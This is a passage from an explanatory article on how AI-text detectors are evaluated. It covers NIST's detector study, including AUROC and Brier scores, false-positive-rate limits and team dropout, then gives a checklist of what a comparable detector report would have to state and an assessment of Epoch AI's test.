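| 3 | 180 | 1,503 | 6 | 161 | 1.7% |

In NIST's study, some detectors separated GPT-4's summaries from human ones perfectly or almost perfectly, while others did no better than guessing. The report identifies teams only by codes, so a reader can't tell which products, if any, took part. The study used at most 180 human summaries, too few to establish an FPR below 1%. NIST's leaderboard instead gives the TPR at an FPR of 10%, which is far too high for accusing students.

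NIST measured whether the scores themselves were reliable with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a detector's score and the correct answer (1 for machine text, 0 for human text), so lower is better. One submission had an AUROC of 0.968 on GPT-4's summaries but a Brier score of 0.234 on the human ones, the same as if it had given every human summary a score of about 0.48. Another had an AUROC of 1.000 and a Brier score of 0.051 on the human summaries. Their AUROCs are similar, but the second would be much safer to use with a threshold of 0.5.

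Iyer and colleagues conclude that detectors generally improved from round to round. The test sets differed, however, and five of the 11 teams had left by the third round. If the weaker teams dropped out, the average would have risen without any detector improving. One team made 92 of the 161 submissions in the last round, so its settings strongly influenced the overall distribution.

NIST is preparing a larger text challenge. Its *GenAI* schedule listed a trial run for September and October 2026 but no dates for the two main phases. By October, NIST had published results only from the pilot.

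### What a comparable report would have to state

Two published results are comparable only if readers can check that the conditions were the same. A report would need to give:

- the detector's exact version and the date of the test;
- the number of human texts, their source, year, language, domain and length, and how many share an author;
- the exact source models, prompts and sampling settings, with separate results for each model;
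- the rule for texts that a model only edited, and for labels such as "Mixed";
- which of the detector's outputs the researchers used, the threshold, and the texts they used to set it;
- the TPR at one or more stated FPRs, with the number of errors and not just a percentage;
- whether the developer trained on the test collection or on texts from the same sources;
- the score for every text, so that others can apply a different threshold or labelling rule.

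Epoch AI's test comes close to this standard. It gives version numbers, the number of errors for each genre and source model, the two kinds of prompt, and the effect of counting "Mixed" verdicts differently. Its data are public. But it uses only each detector's default verdict, so it can't compare detectors at the same FPR, and its 495 human passages are too few to test the FPRs that Pangram and GPTZero advertise.
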